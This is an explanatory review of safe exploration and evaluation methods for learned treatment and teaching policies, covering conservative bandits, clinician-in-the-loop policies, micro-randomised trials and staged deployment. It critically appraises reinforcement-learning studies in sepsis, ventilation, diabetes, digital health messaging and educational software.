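The agent's training should include the rules, because otherwise the agent may learn a plan that depends on an action a shield later blocks. In Shen's *Improving Learning & Reducing Time* (2019), a logic tutor must include at least one worked example and one problem in each level and end the level with a problem. Shen added a count of past choices to the state so that the policy could account for these rules. A hospital that caps a patient's total dose would likewise need to include the running total in the state.

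Exclusions protect people only from dangers someone foresaw. They also prevent the hospital from learning that a rule is too strict. If a mask bars a drug for everyone over 80, the new data will contain no evidence about whether some of those patients would have benefited.

### A budget for exploration

Among the actions that remain, a school or hospital can limit the total loss from trying new ones. In a bandit problem, each person needs only one decision, such as which exercise to set. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, require the learner to earn at least a share $1-\alpha$ of what the usual action would have earned, at every point in time. If $q_0$ is the average reward of the usual action and $q_{a_i}$ that of the action person $i$ received, the budget after $t$ people is

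$$B_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} q_{a_i} - (1-\alpha)\,q_0\,t$$

and it must never fall below zero.

Suppose a tutor's usual exercise earns an average of 0.6 points per student and the school will accept a 10% loss, which makes the minimum 0.54 points per student. Each student who gets the usual exercise adds 0.06 points to the budget for trying new exercises, so 100 students add 6. A student who gets a new exercise and earns nothing uses up 0.54 points, so the budget covers 11 such students. The total is then 60 points for 111 students, just above the minimum of 59.94.

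After that, the budget depends on the results. The algorithm doesn't know the new exercise's true average, so it uses a lower confidence bound, and it revalues earlier students as the bound rises. If scores on the new exercise average 0.7, a 95% Hoeffding bound gives:

| Students given the new exercise | Lower bound on its average | Budget | Further students it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 11 |
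| 11 | 0.33 | 3.7 | 17 |
| 28 | 0.47 | 4.0 | 56 |
| 84 | 0.57 | 8.2 | No limit |

By the 84th student, the bound is above 0.54, so each further trial adds to the budget. The real algorithm takes longer because it checks the budget after every student and needs wider margins to stay valid. If the new exercise is useless, nine more students must do the usual one before each further trial.

Wu and colleagues prove that the constraint adds a loss roughly proportional to $1/(\alpha q_0)$, and that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Halving the permitted loss from 10% to 5% therefore about doubles the added loss. An algorithm that saves up the whole budget before it starts exploring does considerably worse.

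The calculation assumes that the school knows the usual exercise's average score. If the school has to estimate both averages, bounding each one separately can count a shared error twice, as Cheng (2026) shows in *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines*. Suppose the new exercise scores 0.05 higher, but an unusually hard or easy test could have shifted both averages by the same amount, up to 0.05. Comparing the new exercise's lowest value with the usual one's highest suggests that the new exercise might be 0.05 worse, even though a shared shift cannot change the difference. Cheng's algorithm bounds the difference directly, and in experiments it fell back on the usual action much less often.

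The budget protects the group's total result but not each person's, so the 11 students may all learn nothing. A school can offer them an extra lesson, but a hospital cannot make up for a death with better results for later patients. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) sets a stricter rule: the expected result must stay close to the baseline in every episode. An algorithm then cannot use good results for earlier patients to justify worse expected results for later ones.

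In a sequence of decisions, an exploratory policy may also lead to a state from which even the baseline policy has trouble recovering, according to *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Returning a patient to usual care therefore may not undo the harm.

### Leaving the choice to a professional

Software can also narrow the options and let a doctor or teacher choose. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, learn set-valued policies, which offer every treatment whose value is within a margin $\zeta$ of the best:

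$$\pi(s) = \{a : Q^{\pi}(s,a) \ge (1-\zeta)\,V^{*}(s)\}$$

Here $V^{*}(s)$ is the value under the best policy, and $Q^{\pi}$ is the value if the doctor picks the worst option from every later set. Without this worst-case assumption, each set could allow treatments 5% below the best, and a doctor who chose the worst one ten times in a row would lose about 40% of the value. The margin is a percentage because losing five points matters more to a patient whose expected value is 20 than to one whose expected value is 90.

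The team applied this to 20,940 sepsis patients, using 750 patient states and the usual 25 treatments. With a 5% margin, half of the states had more than one option, and healthier states had more options on average. A doctor could then weigh side effects or the patient's wishes, which a reward based on survival does not include. The doubly robust estimate of the policy's value was 84.3, lower than the 91.6 for always choosing the top treatment. Patients treated by clinicians averaged 73.1.

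In some states, the policy also rated very high doses of both treatments as nearly equivalent to no treatment. Tang and colleagues suggest that some patients are so ill that neither choice changes the outcome. Unrecorded differences in severity could also produce this pattern.

The proof requires that patients never return to an earlier state and that no reward is negative, but the sepsis study used a reward of −100 for a death. Adding the time step to the state would meet the first requirement, but with 18 four-hour steps, the 750 states would become 13,500, with fewer records for each.

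### Treatments that may lead to a dead end

It can take less evidence to recognise a dangerous treatment than to find the best one. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, define a medical dead end as a state from which the patient will die whatever anyone does. They fit a Q-function, $Q_D$, with a reward of −1 for death, zero for everything else and no discounting. If it is accurate, $-Q_D(s,a)$ is the lowest risk of death that the best later care could achieve after treatment $a$. The policy must then satisfy

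$$\pi(a \mid s) \le 1 + Q_D(s,a)$$

If a treatment has an 80% chance of leading to death or a dead end, the policy can choose it at most 20% of the time.

The team used sepsis records to train this Q-function and a similar one for recovery, and raised a red flag when the values crossed set thresholds. Among patients who died, the method flagged more than 12% of the treatments given 24 hours before death, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. At 48 hours, it flagged 2.7% of patients who later died and 0.2% of those who survived.

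Because far more patients survived than died, survivors can make up a large share of flagged patients even at those low false-positive rates. If the 48-hour rates apply to the whole test group of 282 patients who died and 2,660 who survived, the flag would identify about eight patients who died and five who survived. Flags that lasted more than eight hours were more informative, occurring in 32.6% of patients who died (about 92) and 0.5% of survivors (about 13).

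A flagged patient may still recover, and Fatemi and colleagues say that nobody should use the method on its own to withhold treatment. Confounding could also make a last-resort drug appear to cause the dead end. The team had not tested the method at another hospital or asked clinicians to review the treatments it advised against.

### Randomising at every decision

When a doctor chooses among several acceptable options, the choice produces new data, but the reasons for it may again go unrecorded. Choosing among the options at random removes that problem. A micro-randomised trial does so repeatedly for each participant. *Micro-Randomized Trials in mHealth* (Liao, Klasnja and colleagues, 2015) proposed this design for phone-based health programmes, which can randomise one person hundreds or thousands of times.

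In the HeartSteps trial, the app could suggest a short walk, suggest a brief movement to break up sitting, or send nothing. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) explains that researchers set the probabilities of these options in advance and need not make them equal. They can make "send nothing" more likely, since people who receive too many notifications start to ignore them.

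However, no option that the researchers want to evaluate should have a probability close to zero. Suppose 40 people each have five decision points a day for six weeks, or 8,400 in all:

| Probability of a suggestion | Expected suggestions | Weight of each when evaluating "always suggest" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,200 | 2 |
| 10% | 840 | 10 |
| 1% | 84 | 100 |

A probability close to 1 causes the same problem for the alternative. All 8,400 decisions come from 40 people, so the trial can measure the average short-term effect of a suggestion much more precisely than it can show which kinds of people benefit.

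Safety exclusions still apply. If a notification could distract a driver, the app does not randomise and sends nothing while the person is driving. Qian and colleagues note that the resulting data can inform only programmes that also send nothing to drivers.

The design works best when an action is low-risk and its effect appears before the next decision. Zhao cautions that randomising a high-risk treatment as rapidly as a mobile programme allows could be unethical.

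### Choosing the probabilities for later evaluation

Researchers who control the randomisation can choose the behaviour policy, also called the logging policy, to suit the evaluation they plan. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, derive the best choice for a single decision with a yes-or-no outcome. If $q(x,a)$ is the chance of success for person $x$ after action $a$, ordinary importance sampling is most precise when

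$$\mu^{*}(a \mid x) \propto \pi(a \mid x)\sqrt{q(x,a)}$$

In one of their examples, option A succeeds 90% of the time and option B 10%, and the target policy chooses A only 10% of the time. The formula gives A a probability of 25%. The example's numbers also show what other choices would cost:

| Probability of A | Success rate during collection | Records needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
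| 25% (best) | 30% | 1,000 |
| 10% (the target policy itself) | 18% | 1,320 |
| 50% | 50% | 1,320 |
| 1% | 11% | 8,500 |

The best logging policy gives a more precise estimate than running the target policy does, and more people succeed while the data are collected. The gain in precision can be much larger when there are many options. In a simulated recommendation system with 10,000 items, 1,000 well-chosen records were as informative as 100,000 records collected by choosing items uniformly at random.

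The formula requires the success rates, which are usually what researchers want to find out. If they know neither these rates nor the target policy, uniform randomisation gives the best protection against the worst case. If researchers have rough predictions of the rates, Douglas and colleagues recommend shrinking each one towards the average for that person, and shrinking noisier predictions more. When there are several candidate policies, they replace $\pi(a \mid x)$ with the square root of its average squared value across the candidates.

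If the target policy is deterministic, as most learned treatment policies are, the logging policy that gives the most precise estimate is the target policy itself. Optimising for precision alone would then mean giving every patient the untested treatment rule, which the safety limits are meant to prevent. The formula also depends on how the analyst codes the outcome. In the example, scoring failures as 1 and successes as 0 gives the better option a probability of only about 4%. An analyst studying survival should therefore score survival as 1, and apply the exclusions and loss limits before optimising for precision.

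### From silent running to a randomised trial

Zhao recommends moving from tests on past records to silent deployment, limited decision support and a controlled trial, as far as the risk permits. Each stage exposes people to more of the policy's influence, so the team should write down in advance what would make it stop:

| Stage | What the team can learn | Reasons to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running: the software makes recommendations that nobody sees | Whether data arrive in time, and how often the policy disagrees with staff | Live data differ from the training records; the policy proposes unsafe actions; it almost never disagrees with staff, so it has little to offer |
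| Supervised advice: a professional sees each recommendation and decides | Whether staff understand, accept or override the advice, and how much time it takes | Staff follow advice they should have rejected; overrides cluster in one group of patients; serious harm exceeds a preset limit |
| Randomised trial: chance decides who receives the new approach | Whether outcomes improve | Harm crosses a preset boundary; a worthwhile benefit has become very unlikely |

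Silent running cannot show whether the policy helps, because patients continue to receive usual care. Supervised advice does affect care, but the results depend on both the software and the staff. Zhao therefore recommends recording how the software presented its advice, how quickly staff responded and when they overrode it. Without those records, a later analyst could not tell whether a doctor had rejected a bad recommendation or nobody had noticed a good one.

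A short supervised stage also provides little reassurance about rare harm. If none of the first 100 patients suffers a serious injury from the advice, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. To rule out a rate above 0.5%, the hospital would need about 600 patients without such an injury.

Even a successful trial tests a policy only with the patients, staff and routines of its time. Zhao recommends continuing to monitor actions, outcomes and overrides after launch. If they change substantially, the hospital should review the policy, return to the previous one or run another prospective test.

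## What learned policies have shown in healthcare

Researchers have tested learned treatment policies on old records far more often than on patients. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 offline reinforcement learning studies published between 2016 and 2026. Three of the studies included a prospective trial in people, two used a simulator, and 45 relied on records alone. The largest studies and the most striking claims come from those 45.

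### The AI Clinician

The best-known learned policy in healthcare is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. They learned a policy for dosing intravenous fluids and vasopressors in sepsis from about 17,000 intensive-care admissions in the MIMIC database, then tested it on about 79,000 admissions to other American hospitals. Later sepsis research usually adopted their 4-hour windows and 25 treatment combinations.

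The policy's value, estimated by weighted importance sampling, was higher on average than the clinicians'. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the recommended ones, but this does not show that the recommended doses are better, because doctors give large doses to very ill patients. A policy that recommends modest doses to everyone will differ most from the care of the patients who were most likely to die, so mortality will rise with the size of the difference even if the doses have no effect on survival.

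Jeter, Josef and colleagues challenged the study in 2019. One of their concerns, which Frost and colleagues take up, was that averaging readings over four hours can hide dangerous ones. If a patient's mean arterial pressure is 50 for two hours and 90 for the next two, the policy receives the average, 70, which looks fine.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues published guidelines in *Nature Medicine* the same year that recommended checking three things: whether the software had access to everything that influenced the doctors' decisions, how many patients the estimate rests on, and whether the policy would behave as intended in use. In their own sepsis work, the estimate rested on very few patients, because hardly any in the test set had received treatment that matched the learned policy.

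Practice has changed unevenly since then. The 2025 vasopressin study used hourly steps, a single yes-or-no decision, three outside datasets and several tests for hidden confounding. Other habits have persisted, including resampling records to regular intervals, which introduces timing errors.

### A rule for starting vasopressin

Kalimouttou and colleagues learned their rule from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals and applied it to 10,217 patients from 227 others. All the patients had septic shock and were already receiving norepinephrine. In the outside hospitals, the rule and the clinicians compared as follows:

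| | Clinicians | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 3,186 (31%) | 8,884 (87%) |
| Hours since onset of shock (median) | 5 | 4 |
| Norepinephrine dose at the start, µg/kg/min (median) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Organ-failure score at the start (median) | 9 | 7 |
| Lactate at the start, mmol/L (median) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

Under the rule, clinicians would treat nearly three times as many patients as they actually did, and would start while the patients' shock was milder. The difference in timing is small, and in one of the three datasets treatment would start an hour later than it did.

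Weighted importance sampling estimated the rule's average reward at 31 points above the clinicians' (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). In the 628 Californian patients held back for testing, the estimated difference was 15 points, but the interval, from −48 to 129, was too wide to show whether the rule was better or worse. The reward combines death with blood pressure, lactate, organ failure and norepinephrine dose, so a difference in points can't be converted into a number of lives saved.

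For mortality, Kalimouttou and colleagues instead recorded whether the clinicians' action matched the rule's in each hour of every stay (concordance). They then fitted a regression that weighted patients to balance recorded differences in severity and earlier treatment. Concordant care was associated with lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 0.73 to 0.91). About 41% of the outside patients died. If the odds ratio were a simple effect on the whole stay, that would fall to about 36%, or five fewer deaths per hundred patients.

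Concordance was also associated with about half the odds of needing kidney replacement therapy (odds ratio 0.47), but not with any difference in the odds of mechanical ventilation (1.00). Three simpler rules, such as starting vasopressin once lactate exceeds 4, did worse than the clinicians.

### The study's own checks

Kalimouttou and colleagues tested their result more thoroughly than most teams do. They report an E-value of 1.46, the minimum strength a hidden factor would need to explain the result away. This value matches the usual approximation for common outcomes, which treats an odds ratio of 0.81 as a risk ratio of 0.90. The same calculation for the end of the confidence interval closest to no effect gives about 1.27, so a weaker hidden factor could make the result statistically insignificant.

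They also ran two tests with negative controls. In one, the outcome was whether a death fell in an odd or an even time block, rather than death itself. Concordance had no significant association with this outcome (odds ratio 1.17, 0.94 to 1.44). But this test cannot detect the confounding that matters most here. An uncontrolled infection makes death more likely in odd and even blocks alike, so it could badly bias the real comparison without affecting this one. The other test replaced the learned rule with one that starts vasopressin two hours after onset in every patient. That rule showed no benefit (1.10, 0.94 to 1.30), which at least suggests that the method does not make every early-treatment rule look beneficial.

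The remaining checks varied the data or the settings:

| Analysis | Odds ratio for death with concordant care |
|---|---|
| Main result | 0.81 (0.73 to 0.91) |
| One health system, adding features of the hospital and unit | 0.87 (0.75 to 1.01) |
| Discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99 | 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11) |
| Two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps | Not significant |
| Equal weights for all parts of the reward | Not significant |

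Changing the discount factor, step length or reward produces a different rule, so these failures don't prove that the original rule is bad, because some of the other rules may be worse. But there is no strong clinical reason to prefer one-hour steps to two-hour steps, or a discount factor of 0.99 to 0.95. A team that had started with any of the last three settings would have had no significant mortality result to report.

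### The critics' case

The most detailed technical critique is *OVISS*, an appraisal titled with the study's acronym on The Bottom Line, a website that reviews critical-care research. Hrishee Vaidya, who wrote the appraisal, later worked with Frost on the simulated insulin trial.

Vaidya first criticizes the reward, which included one point for every hour a patient survived and a 20-point penalty for death. A patient who leaves intensive care for an ordinary ward after 24 hours therefore scores 24 points, the same as a patient who dies after 44 hours (44 − 20 = 24). A patient who dies at the end of the 120-hour window scores 100 points, about four times as many as the one who left after a day. No doctor would rank those outcomes this way, although the other rewards and discounting change the totals.

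Kalimouttou and colleagues report a gain of 29 points on the mortality component of the reward alone. If that gain is on the same scale as the penalty for death, avoided deaths cannot account for all of it, because preventing every death would add at most 20 points per patient. The rest would have to come from points for hours survived.

The Bottom Line also objects that the learning algorithm, fitted Q-iteration, had no penalty for choosing actions that clinicians had never taken in a given state. Pessimistic methods are designed to address this problem, which is a particular concern here because the learned rule would treat 87% of patients, while doctors treated 31%.

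The rule's recommendations and the clinicians' decisions overlap little. Of the 2,362 patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin and clinicians gave it, the starting hour matched for only 338 (14%). Even if all 338 came from the outside hospitals, they would make up less than 4% of the 8,884 patients there for whom the rule recommended the drug. Weighted importance sampling therefore has few close matches to use. The mortality regression uses more of the data, but it too can give a few unusual patients very large weights. Kalimouttou and colleagues capped the weights, and how many they had to cap is a question in the appraisal.

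Murray and colleagues object on clinical grounds that the records lacked the source of the infection, the timing of antibiotics and whether surgeons had drained or removed the infected tissue, all of which affect survival. They also think the simple rules used for comparison were too easy to beat, because few doctors would now wait for a lactate above 4 or a norepinephrine dose above 0.7 before adding vasopressin. They suggest comparing the learned rule with thresholds such as a lactate above 2, a norepinephrine dose above 0.25 or six hours of shock. This seems the most useful suggestion, since the learned rule typically started vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.20. It may do little more than start the drug early, in which case a hospital could use a simple written rule instead.

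The estimated reduction in deaths is also hard to reconcile with trial results. Murray and colleagues report a risk ratio for death of 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04) across randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs. At a death rate of 41%, that is about two fewer deaths per hundred patients, compared with five for concordance, and the interval includes no benefit. The kidney result is even harder to reconcile. Concordance was associated with half the odds of kidney replacement therapy, but the trials found little improvement in kidney function.

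Kalimouttou and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that the earlier trials did not tailor the drug's timing. A drug that does little on average could still help if doctors gave it to the right patients at the right moment, and Murray and colleagues accept that this is possible. A subgroup analysis of one large trial also hinted at a benefit in less severe shock. This argument is a good reason to run a trial of the rule, but it cannot replace one.

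### Agreeing with a policy is not the same as being assigned to it

The doctors in these records were not told to follow the learned policy. Their decisions matched it in some hours and not in others, for reasons that were mostly not recorded.

Those reasons could bias the vasopressin result in either direction. Doctors tended to give the drug to sicker patients, which could hide a real benefit. But when a family and medical team decide against further escalation, the doctors don't add a second vasopressor. The rule still recommends it because that decision isn't among its inputs. The patient then usually dies, which makes departing from the rule look more harmful than it is. Kalimouttou and colleagues mention another possibility, that doctors who start vasopressin early are also watching the patient more closely.

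VentPilot, a system that recommends ventilator settings, raises the same problem. Researchers from Seoul National University Hospital, the Mayo Clinic and two other American institutions published it in the *Journal of Intensive Care* in October 2026. They applied offline reinforcement learning to the records of 3,002 adults and built in the preferences of intensive-care doctors. The results appear in Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026), a commentary by Azra Bihorac, whose own group works on such methods.

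The outcome was ventilator-free days, the number of days a patient is alive and breathing without a machine. Patients whose care more closely resembled VentPilot's advice had 5.0 more ventilator-free days among 283 patients in Seoul and 3.1 more among 1,011 at the Mayo Clinic. VentPilot also had a higher estimated reward than the clinicians under fitted Q-evaluation, but that is a separate measure and doesn't confirm the extra days.

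Bihorac points out that doctors may agree with an algorithm more often when a patient is easy to manage. An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the ventilator settings make no difference at all, and that 1,000 patients split evenly into easy and difficult cases:

| | Ventilator-free days | Care resembled the policy | Care did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 20 | 400 | 100 |
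| Difficult cases | 12 | 200 | 300 |
| Average ventilator-free days | | 17.3 | 14.0 |

The policy does nothing, yet patients whose care resembled it have 3.3 more ventilator-free days, about the same as the Mayo Clinic result. VentPilot's developers weighted their comparison to remove differences like this one, but weighting can remove only differences that appear in the records. They acknowledge the limits of retrospective data and call for further clinical evaluation.

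### Three small trials in patients

The three human trials that Frost and colleagues counted avoid this problem because the researchers decided who would receive the policy's advice. But the trials are very small, and none assigned one group to the policy and another to usual care.

In the best-known trial, *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a system on hospital records to adjust insulin doses, using a learned model of how patients' glucose responds. After comparing its recommendations with those of doctors, they used it to treat 16 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. The patients' average daily glucose improved from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, which met the target set in advance. The trial shows that the system can be used on a ward. But high glucose usually falls under a doctor's care too, so without a control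 group, the trial can't show that the system did better than a doctor would have.

In the brain-stimulation trial, Gao, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) worked with four people who had Parkinson's disease and an implanted stimulator. The usual device delivers constant pulses, whereas the learned policy adjusted their strength from moment to moment. It controlled symptoms about as well as constant stimulation and used less energy. The team also estimated each policy's value from past data before trying it, and those estimates ranked the policies accurately. This is a rare direct check of off-policy evaluation in people, although the conditions were favorable because the device recorded its own actions exactly and could make many decisions in one clinic visit.

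Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence*, tested an app that adjusts pelvic-floor exercises, drinking and toilet timing for men who leak urine after prostate surgery. They trained it on bladder diaries from 150 patients and gave it to 16 others for three months. Its reward depended mainly on whether patients kept up with their exercises, with penalties for abrupt changes to the plan. Clinicians reviewed recommendations when the model was uncertain.

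The median number of leaks fell from 7 to 4 a day, and leakage in a one-hour test fell from 8.5 to 3.5 grams. But many of these men would have improved anyway, because incontinence after this operation often clears up within 3 to 12 months. Fan and colleagues call the findings exploratory and don't claim that the app works.

### PEARL: exercise messages for Fitbit users

Much larger randomised trials have tested policies that send messages to people's phones. These policies learn during the trial, so they are not offline reinforcement learning, but the trials show what personalisation by a learning algorithm can add.

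*A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial called PEARL, which randomised 13,463 American Fitbit users to one of four groups for 60 days. One group received no study messages. The other three received one message a day from the same library, on one of six themes (such as planning or the benefits of exercise), in the morning or the afternoon. For the "random" group, the software chose the theme and time at random. For the "fixed" group, it favoured themes that matched the barriers each person had described in an opening survey. For the fourth group, a learning algorithm chose among the 12 combinations of theme and time.

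The algorithm treated each day as a separate decision. Its reward was the change in steps over the 24 hours after the message, relative to the person's usual level. If someone who normally walks 5,000 steps walks 5,500 after a message, the reward is 0.10. Every week, the team retrained the model on data from everyone in the group.

The main outcome was the change in daily steps between the month before the trial and the second month of it. The intervals here follow from the published standard errors:

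| Comparison | Difference in month 1 | Difference in month 2 (95% interval) | Planned as a main comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned vs no messages | +296 | +210 (46 to 374) | No |
| Learned vs random | +218 | +147 (−15 to 309) | Yes |
| Learned vs fixed | +238 | +135 (−25 to 295) | Yes |
| Random vs no messages | +78 | +63 (−102 to 228) | Yes |
| Fixed vs random | −20 | +12 (−148 to 172) | Yes |

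None of the four planned comparisons was statistically significant. The 210-step advantage over no messages was significant, but it was a secondary result, and it is the least informative about learning because it combines the effect of getting any message with the effect of choosing the message well. The comparison with random messages isolates the effect of choosing well, and the evidence from it is suggestive at best. The learned messages did clearly better than the random ones in the first month, but the gap had shrunk by a third by the second month.

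The algorithm may still have had a lasting effect. With standard errors of about 83 steps, the trial had only about a two-in-three chance of detecting a true advantage of 200 steps. Lee and colleagues suggest that the effect faded because the reward counted only the next 24 hours, so it didn't penalize messages that wear people out over time.

It is also unclear how often the system picked messages at random, as most such systems sometimes do to keep learning. Lee and colleagues define ε as the probability of a random choice and set it at 0.7 or 0.8, which would make 70–80% of the "personalised" messages random. But they also write that a lower ε means more exploration, which contradicts that definition. If ε was instead the probability of following the algorithm, only 20–30% of the messages were random.

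The results fit the second reading more easily. In the first month, the learned group walked 218 more steps a day than the random group. Under the first reading, the algorithm chose only 20–30% of the messages. If each message affected only its own day, each chosen message would then have had to add roughly 700 to 1,100 more steps than a random one, but random messages added only 78 steps compared with no message. Under the second reading, each chosen message would have had to add about 270 to 310 more steps than a random one. This doesn't prove the second reading, since good messages might have effects that last for days. The mix of themes and times that people received is compatible with either reading.

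The result also calls for caution because the analysis included only 7,711 people, or 57% of those randomised (the article prints 68%). The rest withdrew, wore the device too little or turned out not to meet the entry criteria. The analysis kept 59% of the learned group and 55% of the group without messages, so the two may no longer have been quite comparable. It also kept 59% of the fixed group, which gained no clear advantage, so dropout alone is unlikely to have produced the result. Of those analysed, 86% were women, and all were Fitbit owners who had volunteered.

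The people who received no messages still walked 289 steps a day more in the second month than before the trial. They had signed up for an exercise study, and the trial ran from winter into summer. A study with only the learned group, like the diabetes or incontinence trial, would have found an increase of 490 steps but could not have shown that more than half of it would have happened anyway. Uncontrolled survey results can mislead too. In the exit survey, nearly half of the respondents in the no-message group said they would recommend the messages to a friend.

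### StayWell: messages for depression and anxiety

Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues (2025), in *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning*, tested a similar idea on mood. StayWell sends tips based on cognitive behavioural therapy and a related treatment. One group received tips chosen by an algorithm that tried to raise their daily mood ratings, another received random tips, and a control group received only the daily question about mood. The analysis covered 1,121 adults, of whom 949 completed the final survey after 60 days:

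| | Chosen by the algorithm | Random | Mood question only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in depression score (0–24) | 3.14 | 2.50 | 2.66 |
| Fall in anxiety score (0–21) | 2.94 | 2.10 | 2.18 |
| Mood questions answered | 74% | 76% | 81% |

Everyone improved, and the differences between groups in depression (P = 0.23) and anxiety (P = 0.053) were not statistically significant. The anxiety result was close enough to significance that a modest benefit remains possible. People who received tips answered fewer mood questions than those who received none, the opposite of what the team had expected.

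StayWell's algorithm had little data to learn from because it fitted a separate model for each person, using only that person's ratings. PEARL pooled data from its whole group, about 3,400 people at the start. StayWell had 19 choices (six kinds of tip at three times of day, plus no tip), and someone who answered 74% of the questions over 60 days supplied about 44 ratings, or just over two per choice. A person's mood varies too much from day to day for two ratings to show which tip works best.

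Judging by the message counts, the algorithm's choices seem to have stayed close to random. People in its group received an average of 8.0 to 8.4 messages of each kind (counting "no message" as a kind), compared with 8.1 to 8.5 in the random group. The most messages of a single kind that anyone received was 18 in both groups, so the averages probably don't hide strong individual preferences. StayWell may therefore have compared two nearly random ways of choosing messages. Arévalo Avalos and colleagues recognise that the personalisation may have been too weak, and suggest pooling data across people or training for longer.

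Among people with milder depression at the start, the algorithm's group improved by 1.18 points more than the random group. This analysis was done after the main results had been seen, and it was one of four such subgroup tests. Its P value of 0.021 would not be statistically significant after the usual correction for four tests, so the finding is a hypothesis to test in the next trial.

Another weakness is that a coding error kept 97 people in the algorithm's group from receiving the intended messages, and the team excluded them from the analysis. This does little harm if the error affected people at random, but it means the groups compared were not quite the ones that randomisation created.

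### What records and randomised trials can each establish

The vasopressin study and PEARL involve similar numbers of people but support very different conclusions. Kalimouttou and colleagues could study deaths in more than 10,000 critically ill patients without exposing any of them to an untested rule. They showed that doctors' decisions differ widely from the rule's recommendations, and that patients did better when the two agreed. That is enough to justify testing earlier vasopressin. The records can't show how much of the odds ratio of 0.81 is due to the drug's timing and how much is due to everything else that went with agreement.

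PEARL randomly assigned participants to groups, so a difference between the groups comes from the messages, apart from random error and dropout. But the result applies only to steps, over two months, in volunteers. It is not evidence about giving a drug that constricts the blood vessels to a patient in shock, and a good result for a system that picks one message a day does not validate methods that learn long sequences of treatments from old records.

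What a randomised trial can show also depends on its comparison groups. Without the random-message groups, the PEARL team could have credited reinforcement learning with 210 extra steps, and nobody could have separated the algorithm's effect from that of the reminders. Similarly, a trial comparing the vasopressin rule with usual care alone would test whether starting earlier helps. To test whether the learned rule adds anything, the trial would also need a group treated under a simple early threshold.

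If the rule really cut deaths from 41% to 36%, a trial would need about 1,500 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the true effect is closer to what earlier vasopressin trials found, a fall from 41% to 39%, it would need about 9,400 per group. Usual care already agrees with the rule some of the time, which would shrink the difference between groups and raise both sample sizes. The Utah and Idaho trial of two norepinephrine thresholds will test the idea of starting vasopressin early, but not the learned rule.

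## What learned policies have shown in education

Researchers can test a new policy on students far more easily than on patients. Teaching software can choose exercises at random, which rules out hidden confounding, and the next exercise can usually make up for a poor choice. Researchers have therefore tested most of the policies in this section on real students, but have tested few learned treatment policies on patients.

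*Reinforcement Learning for Education* (2021), an overview that grew out of a research workshop, describes adaptive experiments on online platforms, in which each new student is more likely to get the version that worked best for earlier students.

### Hidden knowledge and late rewards

Unlike blood pressure, understanding cannot be measured directly. Tutoring software has to infer it from students' answers, and students sometimes guess correctly or slip on something they know. Bayesian knowledge tracing, a common model of learning, treats each skill as either learned or not and allows for both kinds of error. Suppose 40% of students know a rule, those who know it slip 10% of the time, and the rest guess correctly 25% of the time. Ignoring any learning between problems, one correct answer raises the probability that a student knows the rule to 71%, two raise it to 90%, and three to 97%. A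 tutor that moves on at 95% certainty would therefore have to set at least three problems on every such rule.

The reward also comes late, since the natural measure is a test at the end of the course. Rewarding correct answers along the way is a risky substitute. Gao, Ju and colleagues (2023) warn in *HOPE* that many teaching methods that boost short-term performance may not work over the long term.

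Classes are small for experiments that compare several policies. One study of a university probability course included 1,307 students over seven semesters, or about 187 a semester. Comparing four policies in one semester would leave fewer than 50 students for each.

### A fractions game

*Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games* (Mandel, Liu and colleagues, 2014) reported an early success with Refraction, a game that teaches fractions by having players split laser beams to power spaceships. The policy decided which concept a player would meet next.

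The team first had to decide how much of a player's history to include in the state. The options are hard to compare using fitted models, because each state representation produces its own model and a policy can look excellent in a model that is wrong. Importance sampling doesn't need a fitted model, so it can score policies that use different states on the same scale.

Mandel and colleagues learned policies from some of the players' records and scored them on other records. They used the scores to choose a more compact set of features, then tested the best policies on 2,000 new players. The learned adaptive policy did significantly better than both a random order and one designed by an expert, raising the team's measure of achievement by 32%.

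That measure was taken within the game, so the result doesn't show that players became better at fractions on paper. Players could also quit whenever they liked, and importance sampling can be biased towards policies that produce short trajectories. Only the live test could show whether this bias had distorted the offline ranking.

### Testing a policy on several student models

Many researchers fit a model of how students learn, find the best policy for that model, and use the same model to predict how much students will gain. The prediction is usually too optimistic because the policy is optimized for the model, including its mistakes. If the model assumes that students never forget, for example, the best policy never reviews old material, and the simulated students do well without review.

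Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill (2017), in *Robust Evaluation Matrix*, propose testing each policy on several student models, including ones that played no part in producing it. An invented example with predicted test scores shows how this works:

| Simulated students | Current order | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, used to learn policy A | 60 | 85 | 70 |
| Model 2 | 62 | 64 | 68 |
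| Model 3 | 70 | 63 | 74 |

Policy A has a predicted gain of 25 points under its own model, almost no gain under the second, and a loss under the third. Policy B has a predicted gain of less than 25 points, but it is predicted to beat the current order under all three models, so it is the better candidate for a classroom trial.

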